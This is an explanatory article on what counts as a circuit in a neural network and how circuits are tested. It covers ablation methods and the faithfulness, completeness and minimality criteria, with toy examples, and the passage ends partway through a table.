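# What Counts as a Circuit in a Neural Network, and How Circuits Are Tested for Faithfulness, Completeness and Minimality

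## Background: networks as graphs, tasks and knockouts

A circuit is a part of a neural network that researchers claim is responsible for a particular behaviour. The behaviour is usually narrow, such as continuing a phrase that has already occurred once, picking the right name at the end of a sentence, or completing the end date of a war so that it isn't earlier than the start date. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, use the term "circuit hypothesis" for the general claim that language models carry out their abilities through small subnetworks. The search for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a trained network into steps that a person can follow. Reverse-engineering is needed because nobody writes these steps beforehand, and training only adjusts the network's numerical weights until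 its predictions are good, without producing a description of how the network works.

A proposed circuit can look convincing but omit parts that matter or include parts that do nothing. Two quite different circuits may also pass the same test, so it is unclear whether a behaviour has one correct circuit or many. The answer depends a good deal on how researchers run the tests.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared reverse-engineering a network to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped it would explain the safety problems of present models and help anticipate those of later ones. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, listed more immediate uses, such as predicting how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs and finding and fixing its errors. Researchers' aims have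 since narrowed. Smith, Nanda and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), described how the Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems of direct practical use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar shift at Anthropic, towards safety work that can bring benefits within 18 months. Both teams still study the insides of networks, though, and the claim that some internal part caused an output needs the same kind of evidence whether or not anyone calls that part a circuit.

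### A transformer as a graph

Nearly all the language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. From there on every token position carries a running vector known as the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own. As Elhage and colleagues put it, it is simply the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, and the layers communicate through it. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer changes the stream at a given position like this:

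new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The attention output is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each position up to the current one, extracts information from the stream at those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer transforms the vector at each position separately, using two linear maps with a non-linear function between them. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the last position into logits, one number for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

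This structure makes it natural to draw the model as a computational graph. Each node is an operation, such as one attention head or one MLP layer, and each edge carries one operation's output into another's input. Further nodes stand for the embeddings and the logits. Because the stream is a running sum, a component in layer 10 receives the output of layer 2 as directly as that of layer 9, so the graph has an edge from every component to every component in a later layer. GPT-2 small, the model used in much circuit research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer. Researchers often count three inputs per head: the query and the key, which set the attention weights, and the value, which supplies the content. A head in the last layer then has 432 incoming edges, three from each of 144 earlier nodes, counting the embedding as one node. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023),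 in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a total of about 32,000 edges for the whole model.

A circuit is a subgraph, a subset of this graph's nodes and edges that connects input to output. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model before they start looking for a circuit. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), for instance, treats a whole attention layer as one node, while other work treats single neurons as nodes.

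### Tasks and scores

Researchers specify the behaviour a circuit is supposed to produce by defining a task, which is a set of inputs together with a score for the output. The most familiar example is Wang and colleagues' indirect object identification (IOI) task. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated the inputs from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. A person could solve them all by the same rule: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and give the one that remains.

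The usual score here is the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A positive value means the model favours the right name. Since softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of *d* makes "Mary" *e*^*d* times as probable as "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on such sentences, or odds of about 35 to 1.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to the probability of "Mary" because the logits are, apart from the rescaling, a linear function of the final stream, so one can compare how much each component contributes to the difference. Adding 2 to a logit, by contrast, may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the probability was before. The subtraction also cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as the parts of the model that register that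 a name should come next.

That cancellation narrows the behaviour under study. A circuit that reproduces the logit difference accounts for "Mary" having a higher logit than "John", but it may have nothing to do with why the model predicts a name at all. The score can also rise misleadingly. If a model gives the wrong name a much higher logit, crude damage that pushes it towards random guessing will lower that logit and raise the score. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also checking the two answers' logits separately.

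Other tasks use other scores. For the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the score is the total probability of two-digit endings above 17 minus the total probability of the other two-digit endings. When no particular pair of answers is of interest, researchers often measure the KL divergence between the output distributions of two runs, which is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as they differ more.

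### What to put in place of the missing parts

To test whether a dozen heads form the circuit for the Mary and John sentence, we can run them without the rest of the model, but we must first decide what replaces the parts we removed. As Shi and colleagues point out, a subgraph alone doesn't specify anything that can be run. A head in layer 10 takes as input the sum of everything below it, and it still needs an input vector when most of the terms in that sum are removed. Leaving those terms out amounts to setting them to zero, which is one choice among several.

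Running a circuit means running the entire model and overwriting everything outside the circuit with substitute values. This is called ablation, or a knockout. Three kinds of substitute are common, and each removes different information. For example, a head's output at the end of the sentence might carry two pieces of information: that a name comes next, and that the name is Mary.

Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, which removes both pieces of information. It also removes the head's average output, which later components may use as a constant offset. Zero is an arbitrary value for most components, and Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

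Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of sentences, which removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant. In the example, it removes the identity of the name but keeps the fact that a name comes next. What survives depends on the reference set. If Wang and colleagues had averaged over their own IOI sentences, the average would have kept the fact that one name occurs twice, which is true of all those sentences, and the ablated heads would still have supplied part of the solution. They instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each template so that each position kept its grammatical role. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give an example of such a sentence: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for".

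The average of a component's activations may still be a value that the component never produces. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose mean falls at the centre, where there are no activations.

Resample ablation avoids that by taking the substitute from another actual run. The researcher prepares a corrupted input, a prompt much like the original but with the task-relevant information changed, runs the model on it, saves the activations, and inserts them into the run on the original prompt. Only what differs between the two prompts changes, so the choice of corrupted input determines what the experiment can detect. These are some of the possibilities for the Mary and John sentence, adapted from the list that Heimersheim and Nanda give:

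| Corrupted input | What changes | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, **Mary** gave a drink to | which name occurs twice, and so the right answer | the two opening names and their order |
| When **Alice** and **Bob** went to the store, **Bob** gave a drink to | the names | the pattern of repetition |
| When **Alice** and **Bob** went to the store, **Carol** gave a drink to | the names and the repetition | the grammar, and the fact that a name comes next |

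Resampling can add information as well as remove it. With the first of these sentences as the source, the imagined head no longer carries "Mary" but carries "John", which is evidence for the wrong answer. Replacing all the model's activations with those from this sentence would make the logit difference negative, whereas using activations from the Alice, Bob and Carol sentence should bring it close to zero.

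Adding random noise to a prompt's embeddings is another way to corrupt it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares this with swapping words and recommends swapping, because a sentence with a swapped name is still ordinary, while noise produces inputs unlike anything in training. When noise was used, one head that helps GPT-2 small with the IOI task appeared to hinder it.

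Papers differ in how they knock out the parts of a network outside the circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) mean-ablates them, replacing their activations with average values. *MechRL* (2026), which trains a program to prune the graph by trial and error, overwrites the excluded edges with activations from a corrupted run.

The same tools work on models much larger than GPT-2 small. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on prompts that label a few sentences with invented words such as "foo" and "bar" and then ask for the label of a new sentence. Their score is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, which equals the logit difference for single-token labels. They knocked out heads by mean ablation and copied activations between paired prompts that differ in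 one place. When they replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the other class, such as a compliment with a complaint, the score fell by 2.87 on prompts with six examples. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class and length changed the score by only 0.08. Without this control, the drop could have been due to the change of wording alone.

### Direction and precision

Researchers can insert activations in either direction. Noising puts corrupted activations into a normal run and shows which parts the model needs to keep the behaviour. Denoising puts normal activations into a corrupted run and shows which parts are enough to restore it. The two methods can give different results. In a toy case from Heimersheim and Nanda, a component C gives the right output only if A and B both do. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it, because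 B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough for C, noising one of them has no effect and denoising one of them restores the behaviour. Language models contain both arrangements, so researchers who search in only one direction can miss parts that are involved. Running a circuit on the original prompt with corrupted activations everywhere else is a form of noising, applied to all the excluded parts at once.

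Ablations can also target either nodes or edges. Node ablation replaces a component's output for every later component that receives it, while edge ablation replaces it for only one recipient. If an early head signals that "John" has occurred twice and two later heads use the signal, ablating the early head removes the signal from both, while ablating its edge to one later head removes it only from that head. Miller and colleagues note that edge ablation therefore disturbs fewer causal routes, though it is generally harder to implement and takes more computation.

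### Three criteria

Wang and colleagues set out three criteria for judging a proposed circuit, given a task and a method of ablation. Most later work uses these criteria in some form. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task much as the whole model does when everything outside the circuit is ablated. It is complete if the circuit and the model still behave alike after knocking out any set of the circuit's parts in both. It is minimal if every part of it matters to the task in at least one condition.

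## Competing definitions: what a circuit is made of and where it ends

Researchers can test any subgraph for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, but they disagree about which subgraphs to call circuits. They have used the word for groups of detectors in an image classifier, sets of attention heads, lists of edges, and networks of learned features. A circuit's boundary differs across these usages.

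### From features to attention heads to edges

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term for parts of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. It defines a circuit as a subgraph whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weights between features in adjacent layers. A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, and is often a single neuron. In one example, a neuron that responds to curves of a certain orientation receives input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. Each detector connects to it through a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. When the earlier detector has the same orientation, the positive weights in its grid lie along a curve, so the later neuron responds when matching pieces of curve appear all along that curve. Earlier detectors of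 the opposite orientation inhibit the later neuron.

Olah and colleagues found this circuit by reading the algorithm off the weights, without using a task or an ablation. As a check, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand and got units that behaved much like the originals. They focused on the strongest connections and left out many weaker ones. The curve circuit spans two layers inside the network and explains how one feature arises from others, but it includes neither the input image nor the output label.

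Wang and colleagues started from a behaviour instead. Their circuit is the subgraph responsible for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. Its nodes are built-in components of the model, which they acknowledged was coarser than using features. Each node is one attention head at one token position, so a head that matters only at the last word belongs to the circuit only there. This choice affects how small the circuit looks, since it contains 18% of GPT-2 small's heads (26 of 144) but only 1.1% of the pairs of head and position. They also left the MLP layers intact in their main experiments, so the circuit could always rely on them. The model fails at the task when every MLP layer after the first is knocked out.

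A list of nodes doesn't settle how the nodes are connected. Suppose a circuit contains heads A, B and C, in layers 1, 2 and 3. As a set of nodes it allows A to influence C both directly and through B, whereas a set of edges can keep the route through B and cut the direct one. Conmy and colleagues built an algorithm, ACDC, that searches for circuits of this kind. It works backwards from the output and tries replacing the activation on each edge with the one from a corrupted input. If *G* is the full model, *H* the current subgraph and *H*′ the subgraph without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge for good when

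KL(*G*, *H*′) − KL(*G*, *H*) < τ

where KL is the divergence between the two output distributions and τ is a threshold that the researcher picks. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. On the task of completing the end date of a war, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. The advantage of edges, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), is that they capture how later heads build on the results of earlier ones.

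Researchers sometimes describe a circuit at one level and test it at another. Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues specified edges but tested nodes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the chosen edges, from source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any node where a chosen edge starts. Source-level evaluation tests a larger graph than the one the researcher reported.

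Defining a circuit as a set of whole paths is more specific than defining it as a set of edges. If A and D both feed B, and B feeds both C and E, a set of edges permits all four routes through B, while a set of paths could keep only A–B–C and D–B–E. But the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing them is often impractical.

### Formal definitions

Shi and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph that includes the model's input and output nodes and a subset of edges connecting the input to the output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies very small networks in which each node is a single neuron, and defines a circuit as a subgraph that contains at least one path from some of the input nodes to some of the output nodes.

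A circuit needs a path from input to output because it is supposed to turn one into the other. Without that path, if all activations outside the circuit were corrupted, the output would depend only on the corrupted prompt. The requirement excludes the curve circuit in InceptionV1, which would count only as a fragment. But the entire network meets it, as does a single chain of edges unrelated to the behaviour. The wording of Méloux and colleagues also allows nodes that lead nowhere, as long as the subgraph contains a complete path elsewhere. These definitions only specify what kind of object a circuit is, so experiments are needed to connect a particular circuit to a behaviour.

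### Features, subspaces and parameters

Attention heads and neurons are convenient units because the architecture supplies them, but a network may not divide its work by head or neuron. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neither neurons, heads nor layers are natural parts. Single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, some representations may extend over several layers, and a whole layer seems too coarse. Olah and colleagues had already found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings. Similarly, a circuit of heads can show that information moves from the second "John" to the end of the sentence, but if the head that moves it also does another job,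 the circuit contains both jobs and ablating the head removes both.

One response is to return to features, which researchers now usually learn with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

*h*(*x*) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

Here *h*(*x*) is the activation on input *x*, each φ is a feature's direction, and each α is its strength on that input, which is zero for most features. The dictionary can contain many more features than the layer has neurons. A circuit of features can show differences that a head-level circuit can't, such as which of several meanings a component passes on. But its nodes come from the second network's approximation of the activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without following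 the computation the model performs, and that a feature with a clear meaning may play no causal role.

A circuit can also be made of subspaces, which are sets of directions within the activations. A subspace can represent a variable that is spread across many neurons, so that no single neuron or head holds it. In the approach that Méloux and colleagues call "what-then-where", a researcher first proposes an algorithm and then searches for subspaces that behave like its variables. For the Mary and John task, one variable might be "the name that occurs twice". The researcher copies the contents of the candidate subspace from a run on one sentence into a run on another, makes the same change to the variable in the algorithm, and checks whether the network and the algorithm then give the same answer. This method depends on having the right algorithm in mind, and Méloux and colleagues note that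 nobody has a systematic way to choose which algorithms to try.

Researchers can also select individual weights. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the weights that let a language model make bigram predictions, which are guesses at the next token based only on the current one. They froze the model and trained a mask *M*, with one number between 0 and 1 for each weight outside the embeddings and normalisation layers, to minimise

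cross-entropy(bigram predictions, masked model's predictions) + λ‖*M*‖₁ / |*M*|

The last term is the share of weights kept, multiplied by a penalty λ. Training pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1. In models of up to about a billion parameters, the results stopped improving at roughly 10 million weights, whatever the model's size. In Pythia 1B, keeping 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings gave token-by-token losses that had a correlation of 0.959 with those of a true bigram model.

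A mask over weights can keep parts of different heads and layers. It applies to any text because the discarded weights are set to zero, which requires no reference sentences. However, it doesn't provide a sequence of steps. Chang and Bergen chose the word "subnetwork" over "circuit" because the weights they found need not belong to particular heads and layers that carry out intermediate operations.

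The choice of unit can also determine whether two models appear to share a circuit. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to predict the next step of short logical proofs. When they compared groups of connections, the circuits in the two versions overlapped little, sometimes barely more than expected by chance. The sets of most important heads overlapped much more. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random instead of by a fixed rule.

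### How the task and the reference inputs set the boundary

Even once the units are chosen, a circuit's boundary depends on what information the ablated parts still supply. If an ablation leaves some piece of information in place everywhere, the circuit can use it without including the components that normally compute it.

In the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues used mean ablation with averages from three-name prompts, which preserve the information that a name comes next. Zero ablation removes that information. Miller and colleagues observe that a researcher should use zero ablation if the circuit is meant to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation if it is meant to include only the mechanism that picks the name.

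| What the model must work out | Zero ablation | Average over three-name sentences | Average over the task's own sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name comes next | circuit must supply it | supplied from outside | supplied from outside |
| One name occurs twice | circuit must supply it | circuit must supply it | supplied from outside |
| Which name is right | circuit must supply it | circuit must supply it | circuit must supply it |

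The score must also change when the information is missing. The logit difference cancels anything that raises both names equally, so a search guided by it could leave out the name-predicting mechanism even under zero ablation. The probability of the right name, which averages 49% in GPT-2 small, would fall without that mechanism.

The same reasoning applies to the task of predicting the year a war ended. Shi and colleagues describe replacing a start year such as 1973 with 1901, which removes the lower limit on the end year but keeps the century and the form of the sentence. The resulting circuit should contain the parts that compare years and can omit those that detect that two digits come next. Sheng and Fu add that, in the indirect-object task, swapping the names and altering the sentence template can make different heads seem necessary, and the model's behaviour alone can't show whether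 the mechanism differs. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit unless the researcher also specifies the ablation and the score. They found this even in tiny models compiled from known programs.

What a circuit includes also depends on the prompts used to find it. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a capability, which researchers judge on a whole dataset, from circuits for a single query, which trace how the model produced one answer. A part that matters only for a few unusual prompts may be essential to a single-query circuit but barely affect the average over a dataset. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier work in which a standard search method returned markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrased the prompts for the same behaviour.

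### Three claims about "the circuit for X"

Researchers who present a circuit for a behaviour may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence: that the subgraph is enough to produce the behaviour, that the model actually uses it, or that it carries out a particular algorithm.

A faithfulness test supports only the claim that a subgraph is enough to produce a behaviour, and a search can find such a subgraph even when the whole model doesn't show that behaviour. Pythia 1B is not a bigram model, since its losses have a correlation of only 0.632 with bigram losses, but the best subnetwork inside it reaches 0.987. Chang and Bergen even found bigram subnetworks in randomly initialised models, particularly after adding trained embeddings, although the match was poorer. They therefore also removed the subnetworks from the trained models, whose performance fell drastically.

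That second experiment gives evidence about whether the model uses the parts in question. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for circuit research, adopts this stronger standard by defining a circuit as the small mechanism the model actually uses and treating the rest as largely irrelevant. Parts can be enough to produce a behaviour without being needed for it, as when two routes do the same job. They can also be needed without being enough, as when a component performs one step of a longer process. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that copy the right name to the output only when the heads that usually do so are knocked out. A circuit that contained these backups instead of the usual heads might pass a faithfulness test even though the backups do little of the copying in a normal run.

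The claim about an algorithm adds an account of what each part does. Wang and colleagues say that groups of heads in their circuit find the repeated name, suppress attention to it, and copy the remaining name to the output. Méloux and colleagues separate the location of a computation from its interpretation. In their terms an explanation consists of a circuit *S* and a mapping τ that translates activations into the values of the algorithm's variables. The mapping has to be consistent, meaning that for activations *h*,

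τ(network step(*h*)) = algorithm step(τ(*h*))

In other words, running the network and then translating gives the same value as translating first and then running the algorithm. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) similarly describes specifying a circuit by its correspondence with a causal model that people understand. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats finding the subgraph and explaining its parts as separate phases of research.

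Careful work on the algorithm can still go wrong. Barez and colleagues describe three attempts to explain small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A 2023 study proposed one algorithm, a 2024 study called that account incomplete and proposed another, and a 2025 study argued that both were incomplete and offered a broader framework that covers them.

### A working label or a real part of the network

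Bayat Makou and colleagues explicitly use "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on a task. They accept that which subgraph qualifies depends on how researchers draw the graph, select the edges and measure faithfulness. They object to phrases such as "the IOI circuit" because these suggest that each model has a single circuit for each task. Sheng and Fu also hold that preserved behaviour doesn't identify a unique circuit, and they want papers to report how the researchers extracted and compared their graphs. One commenter in the online discussion *What is a circuit?* doubts that circuits describe reality well enough for anyone to catalogue all those in a network.

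Olah and colleagues treated circuits as objects of natural science, comparable to cells under a microscope. They argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a realist view in more detail. They hold that a trained network contains its own explanation of its behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation, and that researchers try to extract it. An explanation that matches only the model's outputs has behavioural faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the activations it predicts at each layer to be close to those in the model. They say that without an ur-explanation as the target, claims that two circuits are equivalent could only be about behavioural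 statistics.

Barez and colleagues take a position between these. They regard a circuit as a description of a mechanism inside the model. Any particular description is, in their view, the best one that current evidence supports, but others may fit that evidence equally well.

A realist can accept that the boundary depends on the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the usual contrast between inner mechanism and outward behaviour misleading, since philosophers of science have long held that scientists need behavioural data to work out plausible mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness relative to a set of inputs. They also argue that the ur-explanation is unique, which would give researchers something definite to be right or wrong about. But to get from a complete account of the model's steps to a circuit of 26 heads, someone would still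 have to decide which steps belong to the task and which to take for granted.

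## The three criteria and where they conflict

Wang and colleagues define all three criteria with one quantity, F(C), the model's average task score with everything outside circuit C knocked out. For the indirect-object task, the score is the logit difference. F(M) is the average for the whole model, and F(∅) is the average with every part knocked out. If K is a set of parts, then C ∖ K and M ∖ K are the circuit and the model without those parts.

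- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|, the incompleteness score, should be small for every subset K of the circuit.
- Minimality: for every node v in the circuit, some set K of other circuit nodes should make |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| large.

Faithfulness compares the circuit with the full model. Completeness repeats the comparison after removing the same components from both. Minimality compares the circuit after some components are removed with the same circuit after v is removed too. In the main text of Wang and colleagues' paper, the minimality formula is |F(C ∖ {v}) − F(C ∖ K)|, but the paper's worked example and plotted results use the version given here.

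Showing that a circuit is complete requires checking every set K, though one K is enough to show that it is incomplete. A circuit of 26 nodes has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues checked only a sample. They tried random subsets, whole groups of heads with the same role, and sets that a greedy search built node by node to maximize the score. Minimality is easier to establish, because each node needs only one suitable K.

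### Two routes to the same answer

Wang and colleagues explain the need for completeness with an imaginary model that contains two identical chains of nodes, a₁ and a₂ in the first and b₁ and b₂ in the second. A chain works only if both its nodes do. An OR operation combines the chains, so the model scores 1 if at least one chain works and 0 otherwise.

The first chain alone scores 1, the same as the whole model, so it is perfectly faithful. But it is incomplete. Let K be the whole first chain. Knocking K out of the circuit leaves nothing, which scores 0, but knocking K out of the model leaves the second chain, which scores 1. The incompleteness score is the difference, 1, which is the highest possible value here.

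The two chains together are complete. They also pass the minimality test, although half of their nodes would be enough for the task. When v = a₁ and K is empty, knocking out a₁ changes nothing, because the second chain still works. But when K is {b₁, b₂}, the circuit scores 1 with a₁ and 0 without it, so a₁ passes. The same argument works for the other three nodes. The test does exclude a node that never matters, such as b₁ in the circuit {a₁, a₂, b₁}, where its chain is incomplete because b₂ is missing.

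Some researchers define minimality differently. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) define the minimal circuit as the one with the fewest nodes. They find circuits by training a mask to minimise a faithfulness loss plus a penalty of λ per node. In the two-chain model, one chain and two chains have the same faithfulness loss, but the second chain adds 2λ to the penalty. A search that fully minimises this objective will drop one of the chains for any positive λ, and the objective doesn't determine which. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee completeness.

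Shi and colleagues test minimality one edge at a time without first knocking out a set K. They measure how much the circuit's score changes, on average, when they cut an edge *e*:

δ(*e*, C) = average of |score(C) − score(C without *e*)|

To decide whether a change is large enough to matter, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, cut one of the path's edges, and use the effect of that cut as a reference. In the two-chain circuit, cutting any single edge changes nothing, so every edge looks unnecessary, but cutting one edge in each chain breaks the circuit. This four-node circuit is minimal according to Wang and colleagues, made up of unnecessary edges according to Shi and colleagues, and twice as large as it should be according to Mondorf and colleagues.

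The three criteria also overlap. In the forum post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván point out that K may be the empty set, in which case the incompleteness score is |F(C) − F(M)|. A circuit therefore has to be faithful to be complete. When a researcher reports only a high incompleteness score, readers can't tell whether the circuit lacks a second route or performs the task badly.

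### Removing the circuit

K can also be the entire circuit. The incompleteness score is then |F(∅) − F(M ∖ C)|, which is small if the model does as badly without the circuit as it does with every part knocked out. Many later papers use this removal test in place of the test over all subsets and still call it completeness.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, adopted the removal test because nobody can compute the score for every K and they consider a random sample of subsets unreliable. They want the model to perform close to chance once the circuit is removed. Their algorithm trains a mask over weights and edges, with a loss term that pushes the remaining network towards giving every candidate answer the same probability. They report that models could still do the tasks adequately without the circuits found by earlier patching methods, so those circuits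 had left out important parts.

Papers often rescale the scores so that 1 stands for the whole model and 0 for a model with every part knocked out. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses these formulas:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

completeness = (F(M ∖ C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so confusingly a lower completeness score is better. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, reverse the scale and call the result "kill":

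kill = (F(M) − F(M ∖ C)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

This equals one minus the completeness score above. They knock out only attention heads, so their F(∅) is the score with all the candidate heads knocked out.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses simpler ratios, dividing the expected word's probability after part of the model is set to zero by its probability in the intact model. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the intact model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons keeps 95% of that probability when everything else is set to zero, and the model keeps 20% when only those 11 neurons are set to zero. So the circuit is nearly enough for the prediction, but other neurons can produce some of that probability without it.

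Faithfulness and removal are separate tests, since parts can be enough for a behaviour without being needed for it. The two-chain model shows how the results can differ:

| Circuit | Score of the circuit alone | Score of the model without it | Complete for every K? | Does each node matter for some K? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| a₁, b₁ | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| a₁, a₂, b₁ | 1 | 0 | no | no |
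| a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂ | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |

The smallest sets that pass the removal test contain one node from each chain. Removing a₁ and b₁ breaks both chains, but a₁ and b₁ can't perform the task by themselves.

A circuit that passes both tests may still be incomplete. The circuit {a₁, a₂, b₁} contains one whole chain and one node of the other, so it is faithful, and the model fails without it because both chains are broken. But if we knock out a₁ from both the circuit and the model, the circuit scores 0 and the model scores 1. Only intermediate choices of K, like this one, reveal that b₂ is missing. Three other three-node circuits also pass both tests, so a researcher who looks for the smallest circuit that passes both will find four, all incomplete.

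Chang and Bergen call the properties that the two tests measure sufficiency and necessity. They argue that completeness implies both but is often impractical to check, so researchers may do better to test the weaker properties. The table supports their argument, since the only complete circuit passes both tests and {a₁, a₂, b₁} passes both without being complete.

Researchers also disagree about what it means for the model to fail after removal. Yu and colleagues aim for random guessing, while the rescaled formulas use the score with every part knocked out. These can differ, because if the replacement activations come from a sentence with the opposite answer, knocking out every part makes the model favour the wrong name rather than guess between the two. Shi and colleagues instead test whether the remaining network's scores on individual examples are statistically independent of the full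 model's scores. A remaining network that scored equally well on every example would pass this test despite doing the task, while one that scored badly would fail if its small variations in score followed the full model's.

A large drop in the score may also have little to do with the task. Removing a component that the model needs for all text will damage the indirect-object task along with everything else. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore remove the same circuit while the model does other tasks, such as two-digit addition and subject–verb agreement, and subtract the average damage:

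net = min(1, kill) − average over the other tasks of max(0, kill on that task)

A circuit with a kill score of 0.9 on its own task and an average of 0.3 on the others has a net score of 0.6. With the cap at 1, a circuit gets no extra credit when removing it does more damage than removing all the candidate heads. The floor at 0 prevents an improvement on one task from cancelling damage to another.

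### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, trace incompleteness to the way a node combines its inputs. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums its inputs, so each input contributes separately. They built all three gates in a one-layer transformer with two attention heads. Each head outputs a constant 1, except the second head in the ADDER gate, which outputs 1.5. The two outputs add up to *x*, and the gate's output is a function of *x*. The function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged.

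| Gate | Function | Output with both heads | Output with one head | Output with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(*x* − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(*x*) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

Noising one head has no effect on the OR gate, and denoising one head has no effect on the AND gate, as in the toy case from Heimersheim and Nanda. Either intervention changes the output of the ADDER gate. Chen and colleagues conclude that noising finds all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates, while denoising finds all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates.

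Most search algorithms use noising, but they differ in which inputs to an OR gate they return. ACDC tests edges one after another and keeps whichever input it tests second. Cutting the first input changes nothing, so ACDC deletes it, which makes the second input essential. Algorithms that train a mask also keep one input, and the mask's starting values determine which. Other algorithms use gradients to estimate the effect of each edge while all the other edges are intact. These miss both inputs, because the OR function is flat at *x* = 2.

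From these gates Chen and colleagues derive the smallest sets of edges that satisfy each test. For perfect faithfulness, a circuit needs every edge into the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge into each OR gate. To pass the removal test, it needs every edge into the OR and ADDER gates but only one edge into each AND gate. They illustrate this with the following network:

C = (A₁ AND A₂) + (A₃ OR A₄)

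If each gate contributes 1 when it works, the whole network scores 2. Here are the results of keeping or removing the edges from different inputs:

| Inputs in the circuit | Score of the circuit alone | Score of the network without it |
|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 2 | 1 |
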